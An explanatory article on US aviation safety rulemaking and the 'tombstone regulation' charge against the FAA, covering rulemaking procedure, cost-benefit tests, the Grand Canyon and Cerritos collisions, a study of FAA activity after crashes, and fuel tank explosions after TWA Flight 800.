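# Aviation safety rules before and after fatal accidents

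## How US aviation rules are made and what critics mean by tombstone regulation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules for civil aviation in the United States. These rules govern how manufacturers design aircraft, how airlines maintain and fly them, and how long pilots may stay on duty. Since the 1970s, critics have complained that the authorities make or change such rules only after a fatal accident, although someone in government or industry already knew of the hazard. They call this tombstone regulation. The alternative, proactive safety, means acting on a hazard before it kills anyone, once analysis, tests or minor incidents have revealed it.

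### History of the phrase

The earliest use in Barry Popik's *Tombstone Agency*, an online history of the expression, dates from October 1977 and refers to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not the FAA. James King, a member of the board, told a newspaper in Springfield, Massachusetts, that he had watched its investigators at work after an accident on Boston's transit system and had wondered "whether this really has to be a tombstone agency". The board's job is to investigate transport accidents, but King questioned whether it had to wait for one.

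The journalist Lester Reingold made a similar charge against the FAA in 1979, after an engine fell off a DC-10 airliner and the plane crashed in Chicago. He wrote in the Washington Monthly that safety improvements usually had to wait until a disaster put the authorities under public and political pressure, and he called this the "blood-on-the-runway" approach.

Mary Schiavo, then inspector general (internal watchdog) of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, made the tombstone label famous. On 25 June 1996 she testified at a House hearing on the ValuJet crash that had killed 110 people in Florida the month before. According to the hearing transcript, *Aviation Safety* (House Subcommittee on Aviation, 1996), she said that whenever her office found a problem at the FAA, it heard either that the problem had not compromised safety or that there had never been a major crash.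 She said the agency had earned its nickname because "they wait for major loss of life before they will make a safety change". She added that she had not made the name up and that it went back several administrations.

Schiavo also said that between 1983 and 1995 the NTSB had cited the FAA as a cause or contributing factor in 241 accidents, 131 of them fatal, with 970 deaths. That is a bad record, but it doesn't show that the FAA knew of the hazards beforehand, because an agency can also contribute to an accident through poor inspection. At the same hearing Bud Shuster, the full committee's chairman, pointed out that the United States had half of the world's air traffic and only 8 per cent of the fatalities. He and Schiavo could both be right, because the criticism is about when the FAA changes its rules, and a country can have very safe airlines and still fix known hazards late.

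### Three versions of the charge

People who talk of tombstone regulation may mean any of these:

- Rules usually follow deaths. This is roughly what Reingold wrote.
- Rules follow only deaths. This is what Schiavo's sentence means if one takes it literally.
- The FAA knew of the hazard and could have acted sooner.

The fact that rules usually follow deaths proves little about an agency's diligence, because even a perfectly diligent agency would write many of its rules after crashes revealed hazards that nobody had foreseen. Reingold put the number of deaths in US air disasters since 1908 at more than 60,000, so almost any new safety rule comes after somebody has died of something similar.

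A single clear counterexample would disprove the claim that rules follow only deaths, and Reingold's article contains a possible one. About ten years before he wrote, stiffer flammability standards were introduced for the new wide-body jets, prompted by the arrival of these aircraft rather than by a particular crash. The example isn't clear-cut, though, because cabin fires had already killed many people who survived the impact of a crash. In Virginia in 1961, carbon monoxide killed 77 of the 79 people aboard a Lockheed Constellation, all of whom had survived the impact.

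The claim that the FAA knew of a danger and could have acted is the one that carries blame, and it is the hardest to establish. It requires showing who knew what and when, that a workable remedy existed, and that the FAA had the power to order it. Reingold's strongest example is the cargo door of the DC-10. On 12 June 1972, a badly designed latch let a door blow off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Control cables snapped, and the captain landed the aircraft by working the throttles. The NTSB immediately urged the FAA to order a correction on every DC-10. The FAA instead accepted a "gentlemen's agreement" in which the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, promised to modify the aircraft. Nobody had modified the latches on the Turkish Airlines DC-10 that took off from Paris on 3 March 1974. Its door also blew off, and all 346 people on board died. By then, the FAA had known about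 the defect for nearly two years and had had both a remedy and the power to order it throughout that time.

His case about ground proximity warnings, devices that alert pilots who are flying too low, is less clear. The NTSB urged the FAA several times to require them. In 1973 the FAA replied that the system was not yet perfected, would cost $11,000 per aircraft and needed further study. On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain and 92 people died. Two weeks later the FAA adopted the rule. The device is unlikely to have improved much in those two weeks, but agencies seldom write a rule from scratch that quickly. The FAA had probably started before the crash, which may only have sped up a rule that was coming anyway.

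### Who does what

The NTSB cannot order safety changes. It issues safety recommendations, which are numbered requests for action. The FAA must answer them but need not adopt them, and the board grades the answers. The board's vice chairman, Elwood Driver, said in Reingold's article, "We regulate by raised eyebrows." Enforcement and investigation are separate because an agency that did both would sometimes have to investigate its own failures.

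The FAA has the power to make rules, but the office of the Secretary of Transportation reviews them. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House Office of Management and Budget, also reviews significant rules, which include those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more.

Congress can order the FAA to start work on a rule and set deadlines, but the rule may still take years. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Transportation to begin considering, by April 1988, whether to make airlines replace their seats with more crashworthy ones. According to an FAA schedule from 2004, the final rule had still not gone to the Secretary's office more than sixteen years after the FAA opened the project.

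### From advisory committee to compliance date

Work on a rule often begins in a committee. The standing one is the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee. Under the FAA's *14 CFR Part 11*, its members come from aviation associations and industry, consumer groups and the interested public. The FAA gives the committee a problem and ordinarily publishes a proposed rule if it accepts the committee's recommendation. Committees bring in people who know the equipment, but they also take time and let the companies that a rule would bind influence it early. Reingold described a committee on aircraft fires that received a two-year mandate in June 1978 and did not meet until May 1979. Sceptics thought the industry had devised it to delay regulation.

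After that the order of events is fairly fixed:

1. FAA staff draft the proposed rule and an economic evaluation of it.
2. The Secretary's office reviews the draft, and OIRA does too if the rule is significant.
3. The FAA publishes the proposed rule and invites comments. The eCFR's *General rulemaking procedures*, the Department's regulations as they stood in August 2026, give 60 days as the typical comment period for significant rules and at least 30 for others.
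4. Staff work through the comments and revise the text. They must respond to each significant issue that commenters raise.
5. The revised text goes through the Secretary's office and, if significant, OIRA again.
6. The FAA publishes the final rule, which is the binding text, with a date by which airlines or manufacturers must comply.

An undated FAA chart gives 36 months as the "optimal" time for these steps. It allows the Secretary's office 45 days and the budget office 90 days for the proposal, and the same again for the final rule. Congress has set a limit of 16 months from the end of the comment period to the final rule. Committee work and other preparation take roughly 3 to 24 months before the 36 months begin, so a rule that meets no delays takes between 39 months and five years. The rule then allows time for compliance. After pressure from the airlines, the ground proximity warning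 rule allowed two years.

Actual times have varied considerably. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 1975 that a final rule took an average of 24 months after the project was approved, and Reingold noted that GAO had found delays of more than five years. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the FAA had started work within two years on most of the rules prompted by Congress or by safety recommendations, but that the time it took to complete later steps varied.

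These delays complicate the charge of tombstone regulation. If a near miss revealed a hazard today and the FAA started on a rule tomorrow, the rule would take more than three years even at the optimal pace. If a fatal accident happened in that time, the rule would look like a response to the deaths.

### Airworthiness directives and special conditions

The FAA's general rules bind whole classes of airlines, pilots or aircraft, but it also issues narrower requirements. An airworthiness directive is a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a particular aircraft, engine or part. A special condition is a safety requirement the FAA writes for one aircraft design when its existing rules do not cover a new feature. The agency does this while deciding whether to certify the design, so a special condition normally exists before the aircraft has carried a paying passenger.

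The FAA can also skip steps when making general rules. It may issue a final rule without first asking for comments if it finds good cause, for example that waiting for comments would be contrary to the public interest (FAA, 2024). The FAA's head may also issue emergency rules without the Secretary's prior approval (eCFR).

The slowness of rulemaking is no excuse in the DC-10 case, because an airworthiness directive in 1972 would have been enough. It is a better excuse when a hazard affects many makes of aircraft or comes from how airlines schedule and train their crews, since such hazards are much harder to address by directive and usually need a general rule.

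### The cost-benefit test

General rules also have to pass an economic test. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to show that the benefits of a rule justify its costs. For a rule meant to prevent accidents, the calculation is:

yearly benefit = accidents expected per year without the rule × share of them that the rule prevents × loss per accident

The loss includes injuries and wrecked aircraft, but deaths usually account for most of it in an airliner crash. To compare deaths with costs, analysts use the value of a statistical life, the amount they assign to each death a rule is expected to prevent. This value is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not on the worth of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one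 expected death.

If a type of crash kills 100 people once every 20 years, and each life is valued at $5.5 million, each crash costs $550 million, or an average of $27.5 million a year. A rule that would prevent 80 per cent of these crashes is worth $22 million a year, so it passes the cost-benefit test if it costs airlines less than that.

Airlines pay for new equipment at the start, but the crash it prevents might have happened 18 years later. Analysts therefore discount future sums at a yearly rate r, so a benefit B arriving in t years has a present value of B / (1 + r)^t. A benefit of $22 million a year for 20 years adds up to $440 million, but its present value is about $327 million at a rate of 3 per cent and about $233 million at 7 per cent. A rule that cost $300 million up front would pass a cost-benefit test at 3 per cent but fail at 7 per cent.

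The value per life has risen steeply. *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Gribbin, 2008) gives the Department of Transportation's first figure as $2.5 million, in 1993. The March 2026 update of the Department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists $9.1 million for 2012 and a current value of $14.2 million, for analyses with 2025 as their base year. Part of the rise is inflation, which also raises the cost of rules. The table applies these values to the same imaginary rule.

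| Value of a statistical life | Yearly benefit, one crash in 20 years | Yearly benefit, one crash in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million (1993) | $10.0 million | $5.0 million |
| $5.5 million (worked example) | $22.0 million | $11.0 million |
| $9.1 million (2012) | $36.4 million | $18.2 million |
| $14.2 million (2025) | $56.8 million | $28.4 million |

Halving the accident rate halves a rule's benefit. At today's value, a rule costing $40 million a year passes if the crash it is meant to prevent happens every 20 years, but fails if it happens every 40. As flying becomes safer, the next rule is therefore harder to justify, even if the hazard and the remedy are unchanged.

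The same arithmetic can produce tombstone regulation even when no one is careless. If analysts estimate the accident rate from past crashes, a hazard that has not yet killed anyone has an estimated rate of zero, and a rule against it has no estimated benefit. They can use near misses or engineering analysis instead, but those estimates are easier for the rule's opponents to dispute. In the worked example, a second crash within the same 20 years would double the estimated benefit to $44 million, and a rule that had failed the test might then pass. The FAA would have known of the hazard, refused to act and changed its mind after people died, even though it applied the test correctly each time. This still meets the definition of tombstone regulation above, but the fault would lie mostly with the test or the numbers that went into it.

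The Department of Transportation's procedures allow a rule that fails the cost-benefit test to go ahead if a statute or a "compelling safety need" calls for it, provided the agency explains its reasons and why a cheaper alternative won't do. In the preamble to *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), the Department responded to a commenter who thought cost-benefit analysis was inappropriate for safety rules. It agreed that the analysis should be only one of many factors in a decision, but did not accept his description of lives saved as an "intangible" benefit, since it already puts a dollar value on them.

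### White House orders on new rules in 2026

Executive Order 12866 is still in force, and the White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), which President Trump signed on 31 January 2025, adds further requirements. An agency that proposes a new regulation must now identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, unless the law prohibits this, and the savings from the repeals must offset the cost of the new rule. For the 2025 fiscal year, the total cost of each agency's new rules, net of repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". For later years, the budget office sets each agency a cost allowance. The order makes exceptions for rules that the law requires and allows for waivers in emergencies. Trump also replaced the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the budget office's manual for cost-benefit analysis, with the 2003 version.

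The ten-for-one requirement is based only on costs, not benefits. At $14.2 million per life, the imaginary rule above would have benefits of $56.8 million a year. If it cost $30 million a year, it would pass the cost-benefit test, but the FAA would still have to find $30 million of savings in ten other rules unless an exception applied.

The Department wrote the requirement into its own regulations, effective 27 May 2026, and applied it to significant rules. Rules that cost the economy $100 million a year or more also need an additional published notice, which gives the public another chance to comment. The enhanced procedures for costly rules include formal hearings, and a higher tier covers rules costing $500 million or more. Some commenters feared that the changes would delay safety rules. The Department replied that any delay would be minimal and that safety remained its first priority.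 The American Association of Airport Executives, which had supported the change, told members in its *Regulatory Alert* (2026) that the new procedures would make it harder for the FAA to impose mandates, and that the association would use them to push back.

It is less clear how hard the White House is pressing the ten-for-one target itself. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) asked whether the savings agencies reported for the first year came from real deregulation or from housekeeping. Later in 2026, *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, said that the administration's emphasis on the target had tapered off and that recent White House announcements celebrated individual repeals instead of showing that agencies had met it.

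## The midair collisions of 1956 and 1986: how crashes lead to new laws

Congress can bypass most of this procedure by writing a requirement into law, as it did after two midair collisions. The first, over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killed 128 people and led to the law that created the FAA. The second, over the Los Angeles suburb of Cerritos in 1986, killed 82 people and led to a law that required airlines to install collision-avoidance equipment. Engineers and officials had been working on a remedy for years before each crash.

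### The Grand Canyon collision and the Federal Aviation Act

In the early 1950s, American air traffic controllers still used methods from the 1930s. Pilots radioed in as they passed fixed points, and controllers calculated where each aircraft should be in between. A controller could not locate an aircraft to within five miles, according to *FAA's Silver Anniversary*, a history written for the agency's employees (Milner and Garonzik, 1983). Controllers therefore separated aircraft flying at the same altitude by at least 10 minutes, or 30 to 100 miles, and as aircraft became faster, the airways could hold fewer of them.

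The Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, a joint committee of government and industry, had proposed a remedy in 1948. It recommended new radio beacons, instrument landing systems and long-range radar for civil and military aircraft to share. The Truman administration adopted the plan in 1949 but became less willing to fund it during the Korean War. Under President Eisenhower, the Department of Commerce repeatedly cut the budget and staff of the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), which ran air traffic control. By 1955 the CAA had no more staff than in 1947, although airline passenger traffic had doubled since 1949. It had two long-range radar sets, one borrowed from the military and one that the military had discarded.

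There were many warnings before the 1956 collision. In the five years before 1955 there were 65 midair collisions, which attracted little notice because they involved small planes and killed few people each time. Then, in January 1955, a company-owned DC-3 hit a small TWA airliner over Cincinnati, killing all 15 people on board the two aircraft. A study group working at President Eisenhower's request reported in January 1956 that the risk of midair collisions had become critical, and on 10 February he appointed Edward Curtis to draw up a plan.

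Milner and Garonzik treat the Cincinnati collision as a reason for forming the study group. Eisenhower's *Special Message to the Congress* (1958) does not mention the collision; in it, he said he had acted on reports of congestion and inadequate facilities. If Milner and Garonzik are right, even the planning that came before the Grand Canyon collision was partly a response to deaths.

Curtis had been at work for less than five months when, on 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart. Controllers had assigned the TWA flight to 19,000 feet and the United flight to 21,000. The TWA captain asked for 21,000 feet to avoid bad weather, but the controllers refused because of the United flight. He then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds under visual rules, which make pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. They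 agreed, and he climbed to 21,000 feet. Nobody told the United crew, and no regulation required anyone to. The aircraft collided in daylight and good weather. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated accidents, concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time. It also blamed poor facilities and a shortage of controllers for the lack of traffic information.

The first response to the crash was more funding. Less than a week after searchers recovered the last body, the head of the CAA went before the Senate Appropriations Committee and secured enough money for 82 long-range radars and a network of well over 900 radio beacons, the kinds of equipment the committee had recommended in 1948. Before the crash, the Secretary of Commerce had thought $5 million ample for modernising the airways. That sum more than tripled in the year after the crash, and a year later it was 25 times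 the original figure.

Creating the new agency took longer. Curtis recommended it in May 1957, and in August Congress asked for a reorganisation plan by 15 January 1959. Two more collisions followed in the spring of 1958, each between a military and a civilian aircraft. The second happened at Brunswick, Maryland, and the next day Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill with 33 co-sponsors to create a Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was first called. Eisenhower told Congress that he had planned to send his own proposal early in the next session, but that the Maryland collision had made the need too urgent to wait. He signed the Act on 23 August 1958.

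*Air Law*, a law review comment on the Act, argued that it had taken several major tragedies to prompt Congress to act. The timing supports this, but the collisions of 1958 probably hastened the agency's creation by less than a year. The FAA lists the approach of jet airliners as a cause of the Act alongside the collisions, and Boeing already had more than $500 million in advance orders for its 707.

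The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 moved the writing of safety rules from the Civil Aeronautics Board to the new Federal Aviation Agency. Nobody else in the executive branch could overrule the agency's head on safety. The agency became part of the Department of Transportation in 1967, so the Secretary's office now reviews its rules.

The government as a whole knew of the danger and had most of a remedy, so it does badly by the standard used to judge the FAA over the DC-10's cargo door. The CAA is harder to blame, because its head, Frederick Lee, had wanted to continue modernisation while his superiors cut his budget.

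### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known explanation of why old proposals become law after disasters. He interviewed people working on US health and transport policy and published his theory in 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory of three separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream determines whether those in power have a motive to act.

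A law becomes possible when Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics meet. He called this a policy window, and it doesn't stay open for long. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that specialists may need to prepare a solution beforehand, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

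The Grand Canyon case fits this closely. By early 1956 the study group had described the problem and the list of equipment was eight years old, but political support was missing. The plan for a new agency was less advanced. The study group had said that someone should work out what kind of organisation was needed, and Curtis did most of that work after the crash. The collision therefore released money for the equipment and sped up work on the agency plan.

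Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. He also applied it to the sudden spread of a symbol and to a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the term to events that happen at a particular time and place. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is rare, does harm, affects a specific community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same moment. An airliner crash meets all four conditions, but frequent small-plane collisions do not, because they aren't rare.

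Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, but not air crashes. The results differed by type of disaster. Public anger over the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over an oil spill law, whereas the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, whose effects were hard to see, had less concrete results because the two sides were already entrenched. His later work covered aviation through security failures such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) argues that governments can learn from such failures but don't do so automatically, because affected groups first have to mobilise and put forward ideas.

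In the conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) went further and called his original theory "rather mechanistic" and at best incomplete. He now thought that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but do not create policies by themselves.

He also conceded that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until its effects have appeared. This is a real weakness, because anyone can say that there was a window whenever a law passed, and that there was none, or that nobody used it, whenever no law passed. The claim that a solution usually has to exist beforehand is easier to check, because a law passed soon after a crash with a remedy nobody had worked on before would count against it.

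### Cerritos and the collision-avoidance mandate

The equipment that Congress required after Cerritos originated in the response to the Grand Canyon crash, when the airline industry began its first concerted effort to build a device that would warn pilots of other aircraft without help from the ground. The first part of *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces what followed. For fifteen years the FAA mostly followed and supported the industry's work. It began its own programme in 1971, after congressional hearings on collisions, and by 1975 had evaluated three systems. They worked well in some airspace but had severe limitations in dense traffic, and they protected an aircraft only against others that carried the same equipment.

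In 1974, engineers first demonstrated a system that avoided the second problem by using transponders, the radio units that most aircraft already carried to answer radar signals from the ground. Its airborne version caused too much radio interference in heavy traffic. In June 1981 the FAA chose an improved version, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Airline trials began that November, and the first performance standards for the airliner version, TCAS II, appeared in 1983.

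TCAS II sends out radar signals and uses the replies to work out the distance, direction and, where possible, altitude of nearby aircraft. It first warns the pilots of traffic roughly 40 seconds before the closest approach. If the other aircraft keeps getting closer, TCAS II tells them to climb or descend, typically with less than 25 seconds left. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

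On 31 August 1986 an Aeroméxico DC-9 and a small Piper collided over Cerritos, killing 64 people on the airliner, three on the Piper and 15 on the ground, according to Fox 5 DC's *A look back at a 1986 fatal plane crash*. Until then the FAA had relied on manufacturers and airlines to introduce TCAS, a collision-alert system, voluntarily. Less than three weeks after the crash, FAA head Donald Engen announced that the agency would require it on large airliners. "We're going to force the issue," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners* (1986). By then the FAA had spent more than $50 million on research. A few days later, Representative James Oberstar opened a House investigation by asking why it took a midair tragedy to "goad the guardians of air safety into action", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Press for Air-Collision Alert Devices*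 (1986).

The FAA published its proposed rule in August 1987, and Congress passed a similar requirement that December, so Congress did not force TCAS on an unwilling agency. The law did have two other effects, both of which appear in the FAA's final rule, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989).

Congress required airliners with more than 30 passenger seats to have TCAS II by 30 December 1991. Twelve commenters on the FAA's proposal wanted between four and seven years to comply, but the FAA replied that it had no power to allow this. Congress amended the law in December 1989, presumably to extend the deadline, since the Flight Safety Foundation gives the end of 1993 as the date for airliners to have the equipment.

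The second change was that the rule no longer had to pass the cost-benefit test that a 1981 executive order required. The FAA estimated that TCAS II for large airliners would cost $563 million over 15 years, after discounting. It expected two to seven collisions involving large aircraft in that time and valued preventing them at $207 million to $724 million. At about $103 million per collision, the equipment had to prevent between five and six collisions for its benefits to match its cost. There had been two in the previous 15 years, and at that rate the benefits came to little more than a third of the cost.

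The FAA did not need to resolve this because, in its view, Congress had already decided that the benefits outweighed the costs. If the FAA had acted on its own, it would have had to defend the higher estimates in its range against airlines that could point to the accident record. It had already dropped a forecast based on traffic growth after concluding that the air traffic control system was too complex for its model.

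TCAS would not necessarily have prevented the Cerritos collision. The Piper's transponder did not report altitude, and without that information TCAS II can show traffic but cannot give pilots instructions to climb or descend. A second rule was therefore needed, and in June 1988 the FAA required small planes near busy airports to carry altitude-reporting transponders. The law requiring TCAS covered only aircraft carrying passengers, and a pilots' union later petitioned the FAA to extend the requirement to cargo aircraft.

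James Pope, who commented on the proposed rule, thought the FAA had delayed for much worse reasons. He claimed that a proven rival system was ready and that 770 people had died in preventable collisions while the agency developed TCAS. The FAA replied that the General Accounting Office had investigated his allegations twice and found no basis for them. The 1971–75 test results also count against his account, at least for crowded airspace, where airliners were most likely to need such a device.

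TCAS was nearly ready in 1986 but not finished. In later airline trials, engineers were still correcting a fault that could leave the crew without guidance if the other aircraft changed course after the first instruction. The charge of tombstone regulation also does not fit the last years before Cerritos very well. If the FAA had started on a rule when it chose TCAS in June 1981, an optimal 39 months of rulemaking and three years for compliance would have taken it to September 1987, a year after the crash. The FAA's record in the fifteen years after the Grand Canyon collision, when it left most of the work to industry, is harder to defend. According to a 2024 FAA presentation cited by The Air Current, the risk of a midair collision has since fallen by 90 per cent, partly because of TCAS.

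### Why some crashes get more attention

The number of deaths alone doesn't explain why these two collisions led to laws. The GAO's *Air Safety* reports 329 midair collisions in US airspace from 1975 to 1986 that killed 777 people. That is more than nine times the toll at Cerritos, but each collision killed fewer than three people on average, and 290 of them involved only private and other non-airline aircraft.

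Cobb and Primo (2003), in *The Plane Truth*, examined every US airline crash of the 1990s to see which features were associated with heavy media coverage and how the authorities responded. They focused on USAir Flight 427, ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800. They found that when an airliner crashes in the United States, coverage is immediate and continuous. Politicians promise answers and officials often propose new rules, but meaningful change often fails to follow.

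Road accidents kill far more Americans every year than airline crashes do, so the attention airline crashes get doesn't reflect the overall danger. Cobb and Primo partly blamed that attention for making regulation disjointed and reactive. They wanted lawmakers to concentrate on systematic weaknesses, such as outdated air traffic control, and proposed a separate federal agency for aviation safety. The reaction to the Grand Canyon crash is a partial exception to their complaint, because the money went to air traffic control, which they thought crashes distracted people from.

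### Lutte and Bowen's test of the nickname

Lutte and Bowen, in *The FAA: A Tombstone Agency?*, tried to measure whether the FAA does more after a crash. They found no earlier research on the question. They compared the FAA's activity in the 12 months before and the 12 months after each of the six accidents between 1988 and 1999 in which a scheduled US airline flight ended with 100 or more deaths.

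They counted 16 kinds of activity: proposed and final rules, seven kinds of enforcement such as fines and warning letters, and seven kinds of inspection. The enforcement and inspection figures were for the airline that had crashed. To weight the activities, they asked airline safety staff, pilots, FAA inspectors, NTSB investigators and academics how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that each one improved safety. About 60 people answered. The index is a weighted average:

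index = (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₁₆A₁₆) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₆)

Here A is the number of times the FAA did something in the year and w is the experts' average score for it.

| Accident | Place | Deaths | Index, year before | Index, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan Am 103, 1988 | Scotland | 270 | 124.3 | 110.0 | −11.5% |
| United 232, 1989 | Iowa | 111 | 477.3 | 618.8 | +29.6% |
| USAir 427, 1994 | Pennsylvania | 132 | 370.1 | 388.6 | +4.9% |
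| American 965, 1995 | Colombia | 160 | 426.7 | 384.3 | −9.9% |
| ValuJet 592, 1996 | Florida | 110 | 47.3 | 173.9 | +267.6% |
| TWA 800, 1996 | New York | 230 | 240.9 | 349.9 | +45.2% |

Activity rose after all four accidents in the United States and fell after both accidents abroad. Lutte and Bowen concluded that the FAA deserved its reputation. The number of deaths didn't drive the result, since the deadliest accident came before the largest percentage fall and the least deadly before the largest rise. The pattern agrees with Cobb and Primo's findings on coverage of domestic crashes, although Lutte and Bowen suggested media attention only as a possible reason.

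With only six cases, randomly shuffling the four rises and two falls would put both falls on the two foreign accidents one time in 15. Pan Am 103 is also an odd case to include, because a terrorist bomb destroyed it and more maintenance inspections would have been a strange response. The ValuJet figure looks enormous mainly because the airline's index started so low. In absolute terms, the index rose by 127 points for ValuJet and 142 for United.

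The index hardly measures regulation, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in tombstone regulation. The FAA carries out hundreds of inspections at an airline for every rule it issues, and the experts' scores don't correct the imbalance. The experts' answers gave a new regulation a score of about 4.5 and a surprise maintenance inspection 5.5, so one new rule for the whole industry counts for less in the index than one such inspection. Lutte and Bowen classed regulations as not improving safety because they scored below 5, but 33 of the 58 people who answered that question agreed that regulations did improve safety, and only 12 disagreed.

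The separate figures for rules, by contrast, show that the FAA issued more final rules in the year after five of the six accidents, including both foreign ones, than in the year before. The exception was TWA 800, which crashed off New York. The number of proposed rules barely changed, rising by one in total across all six comparisons. Since a rule normally takes more than three years, most of those that the FAA completed within 12 months of a crash must have been under way before it. The counts also depend heavily on where the year begins. The two crashes of 1996, ValuJet and TWA 800, happened less than ten weeks apart, so most of their "after" periods overlap, but the number of final rules rose by five after ValuJet and fell by five after TWA 800.

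The evidence on inspections is better. Surprise maintenance inspections rose by 1,522 at United and by 953 at ValuJet, increases that are hard to attribute to chance. They fell at American over a period that included both of the 1996 crashes, so the rise at ValuJet was probably not part of an increase across all airlines. The FAA seems to inspect an airline more after it has a fatal crash in the United States.

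Lutte and Bowen had no comparison group of airlines or years without a major crash, so their figures cannot show whether the FAA neglects airlines until a fatal crash. United's index was higher in the year before its crash than TWA's was in the year after its own. The only fine above $100,000 in the study was $200,000 against ValuJet, which the FAA imposed in the 12 months before Flight 592 crashed.

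## Fuel tank explosions: twelve years from TWA Flight 800 to a rule

Lutte and Bowen counted new rules for only 12 months after each crash, so their figures for TWA Flight 800 leave out the most important rule that crash led to. The aircraft, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, soon after taking off from New York, killing all 230 people on board. In July 2008, twelve years after the crash, the FAA required airlines to make the vapour in their existing aircraft's fuel tanks less flammable, and gave them until 2017 to finish the work.

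### How a nearly empty tank can explode

Most airliners have a fuel tank in each wing and another between the wings, under the cabin. On shorter flights this centre tank is often nearly empty, which makes it more dangerous because the space above the remaining fuel fills with air and fuel vapour. On many Boeing and Airbus models, air-conditioning equipment directly beneath the tank heats it, and a small amount of fuel warms up and evaporates much faster than a full load would.

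Vapour burns only if there is enough of it in the air. For Jet A, the usual airline fuel, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction, and Maintenance and Inspection Requirements* (2001) puts the minimum temperature for this at about 100°F (38°C) at sea level and about 45°F (7°C) at 40,000 feet, where there is less air for the vapour to mix with. A tank that gets hot on the ground can therefore become flammable as the aircraft climbs. Wing tanks lose heat quickly to the air flowing past them. An advisory committee estimated in 1998 that heated centre tanks contained flammable vapour for up to 30 per cent of their operating time, compared with about 5 per cent for wing tanks.

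There are two main defences. One is to remove every ignition source, for example by keeping fuel gauge wires away from high-voltage cables. The other is inerting, which lowers the oxygen in the vapour space, usually by adding nitrogen, so that the vapour cannot burn even if there is a spark.

Until 2001 the FAA's rules relied on the first defence alone. Regulators and manufacturers assumed that every tank always contained flammable vapour, and concentrated on keeping sparks out. With no second defence required, a single overlooked fault or damaged wire could destroy an aircraft.

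### Earlier explosions

Between 1960 and 2008, fuel tank explosions damaged or destroyed 18 aircraft, according to the FAA's final rule, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008). Nine of the explosions happened in wing tanks and had little to do with heated centre tanks. Of these nine, five involved aircraft using JP-4, a more flammable fuel that US airlines had since stopped using except in emergencies, three were caused by engine fires, and one happened during maintenance. After the explosions of the 1960s and 1970s, investigators usually found a cause, such as a badly modified fuel pump, and engineers reviewed the designs and tried to prevent a repeat.

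Two later explosions should have cast more doubt on this approach. In 1989 a terrorist bomb went off on an Avianca Boeing 727 over Bogotá, and 107 people died. The NTSB concluded that the bomb had punctured the centre tank and ignited the vapour, and that this, rather than the bomb's damage to the structure, destroyed the aircraft.

On 11 May 1990, the centre tank of a Philippine Airlines Boeing 737 exploded during pushback from a gate in Manila, killing eight people and injuring 30. The aircraft was less than a year old, so age and wear were unlikely explanations. Investigators considered a combination of damaged wiring and a faulty float switch, but they never confirmed what had ignited the vapour. This was a serious problem for a policy of removing ignition sources, because an unidentified source could not be reliably removed. Even so, the FAA set no limit on flammable vapour until after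 TWA 800.

### From the crash to the ignition rule

The NTSB recommended such a limit within months of the TWA crash. It asked the FAA to require changes such as nitrogen inerting, or insulation between the tanks and nearby heat sources, in new designs and, where feasible, in existing aircraft. In the meantime, it wanted airlines to change their operations, for example by putting cool fuel from the airport's ground tanks into a 747's centre tank before flight and always keeping a minimum amount in it.

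The NTSB did not determine a probable cause until August 2000. It found that vapour in the centre tank had ignited. It could not be certain of the ignition source, but the most likely one was a short circuit outside the tank that sent excessive voltage into it through the fuel gauge wiring.

The FAA acted fastest on ignition sources. In December 1996 it issued an airworthiness directive on the wiring of 747 fuel pumps, and the industry later inspected the tanks of more than 800 aircraft. Inspectors found rivets and metal shavings inside 747 tanks. On 737s with more than 50,000 flight hours, worn insulation had let electricity arc from a pump's wires to the surrounding metal conduit in nine reported cases. In one, the arc had burned through the conduit into the tank.

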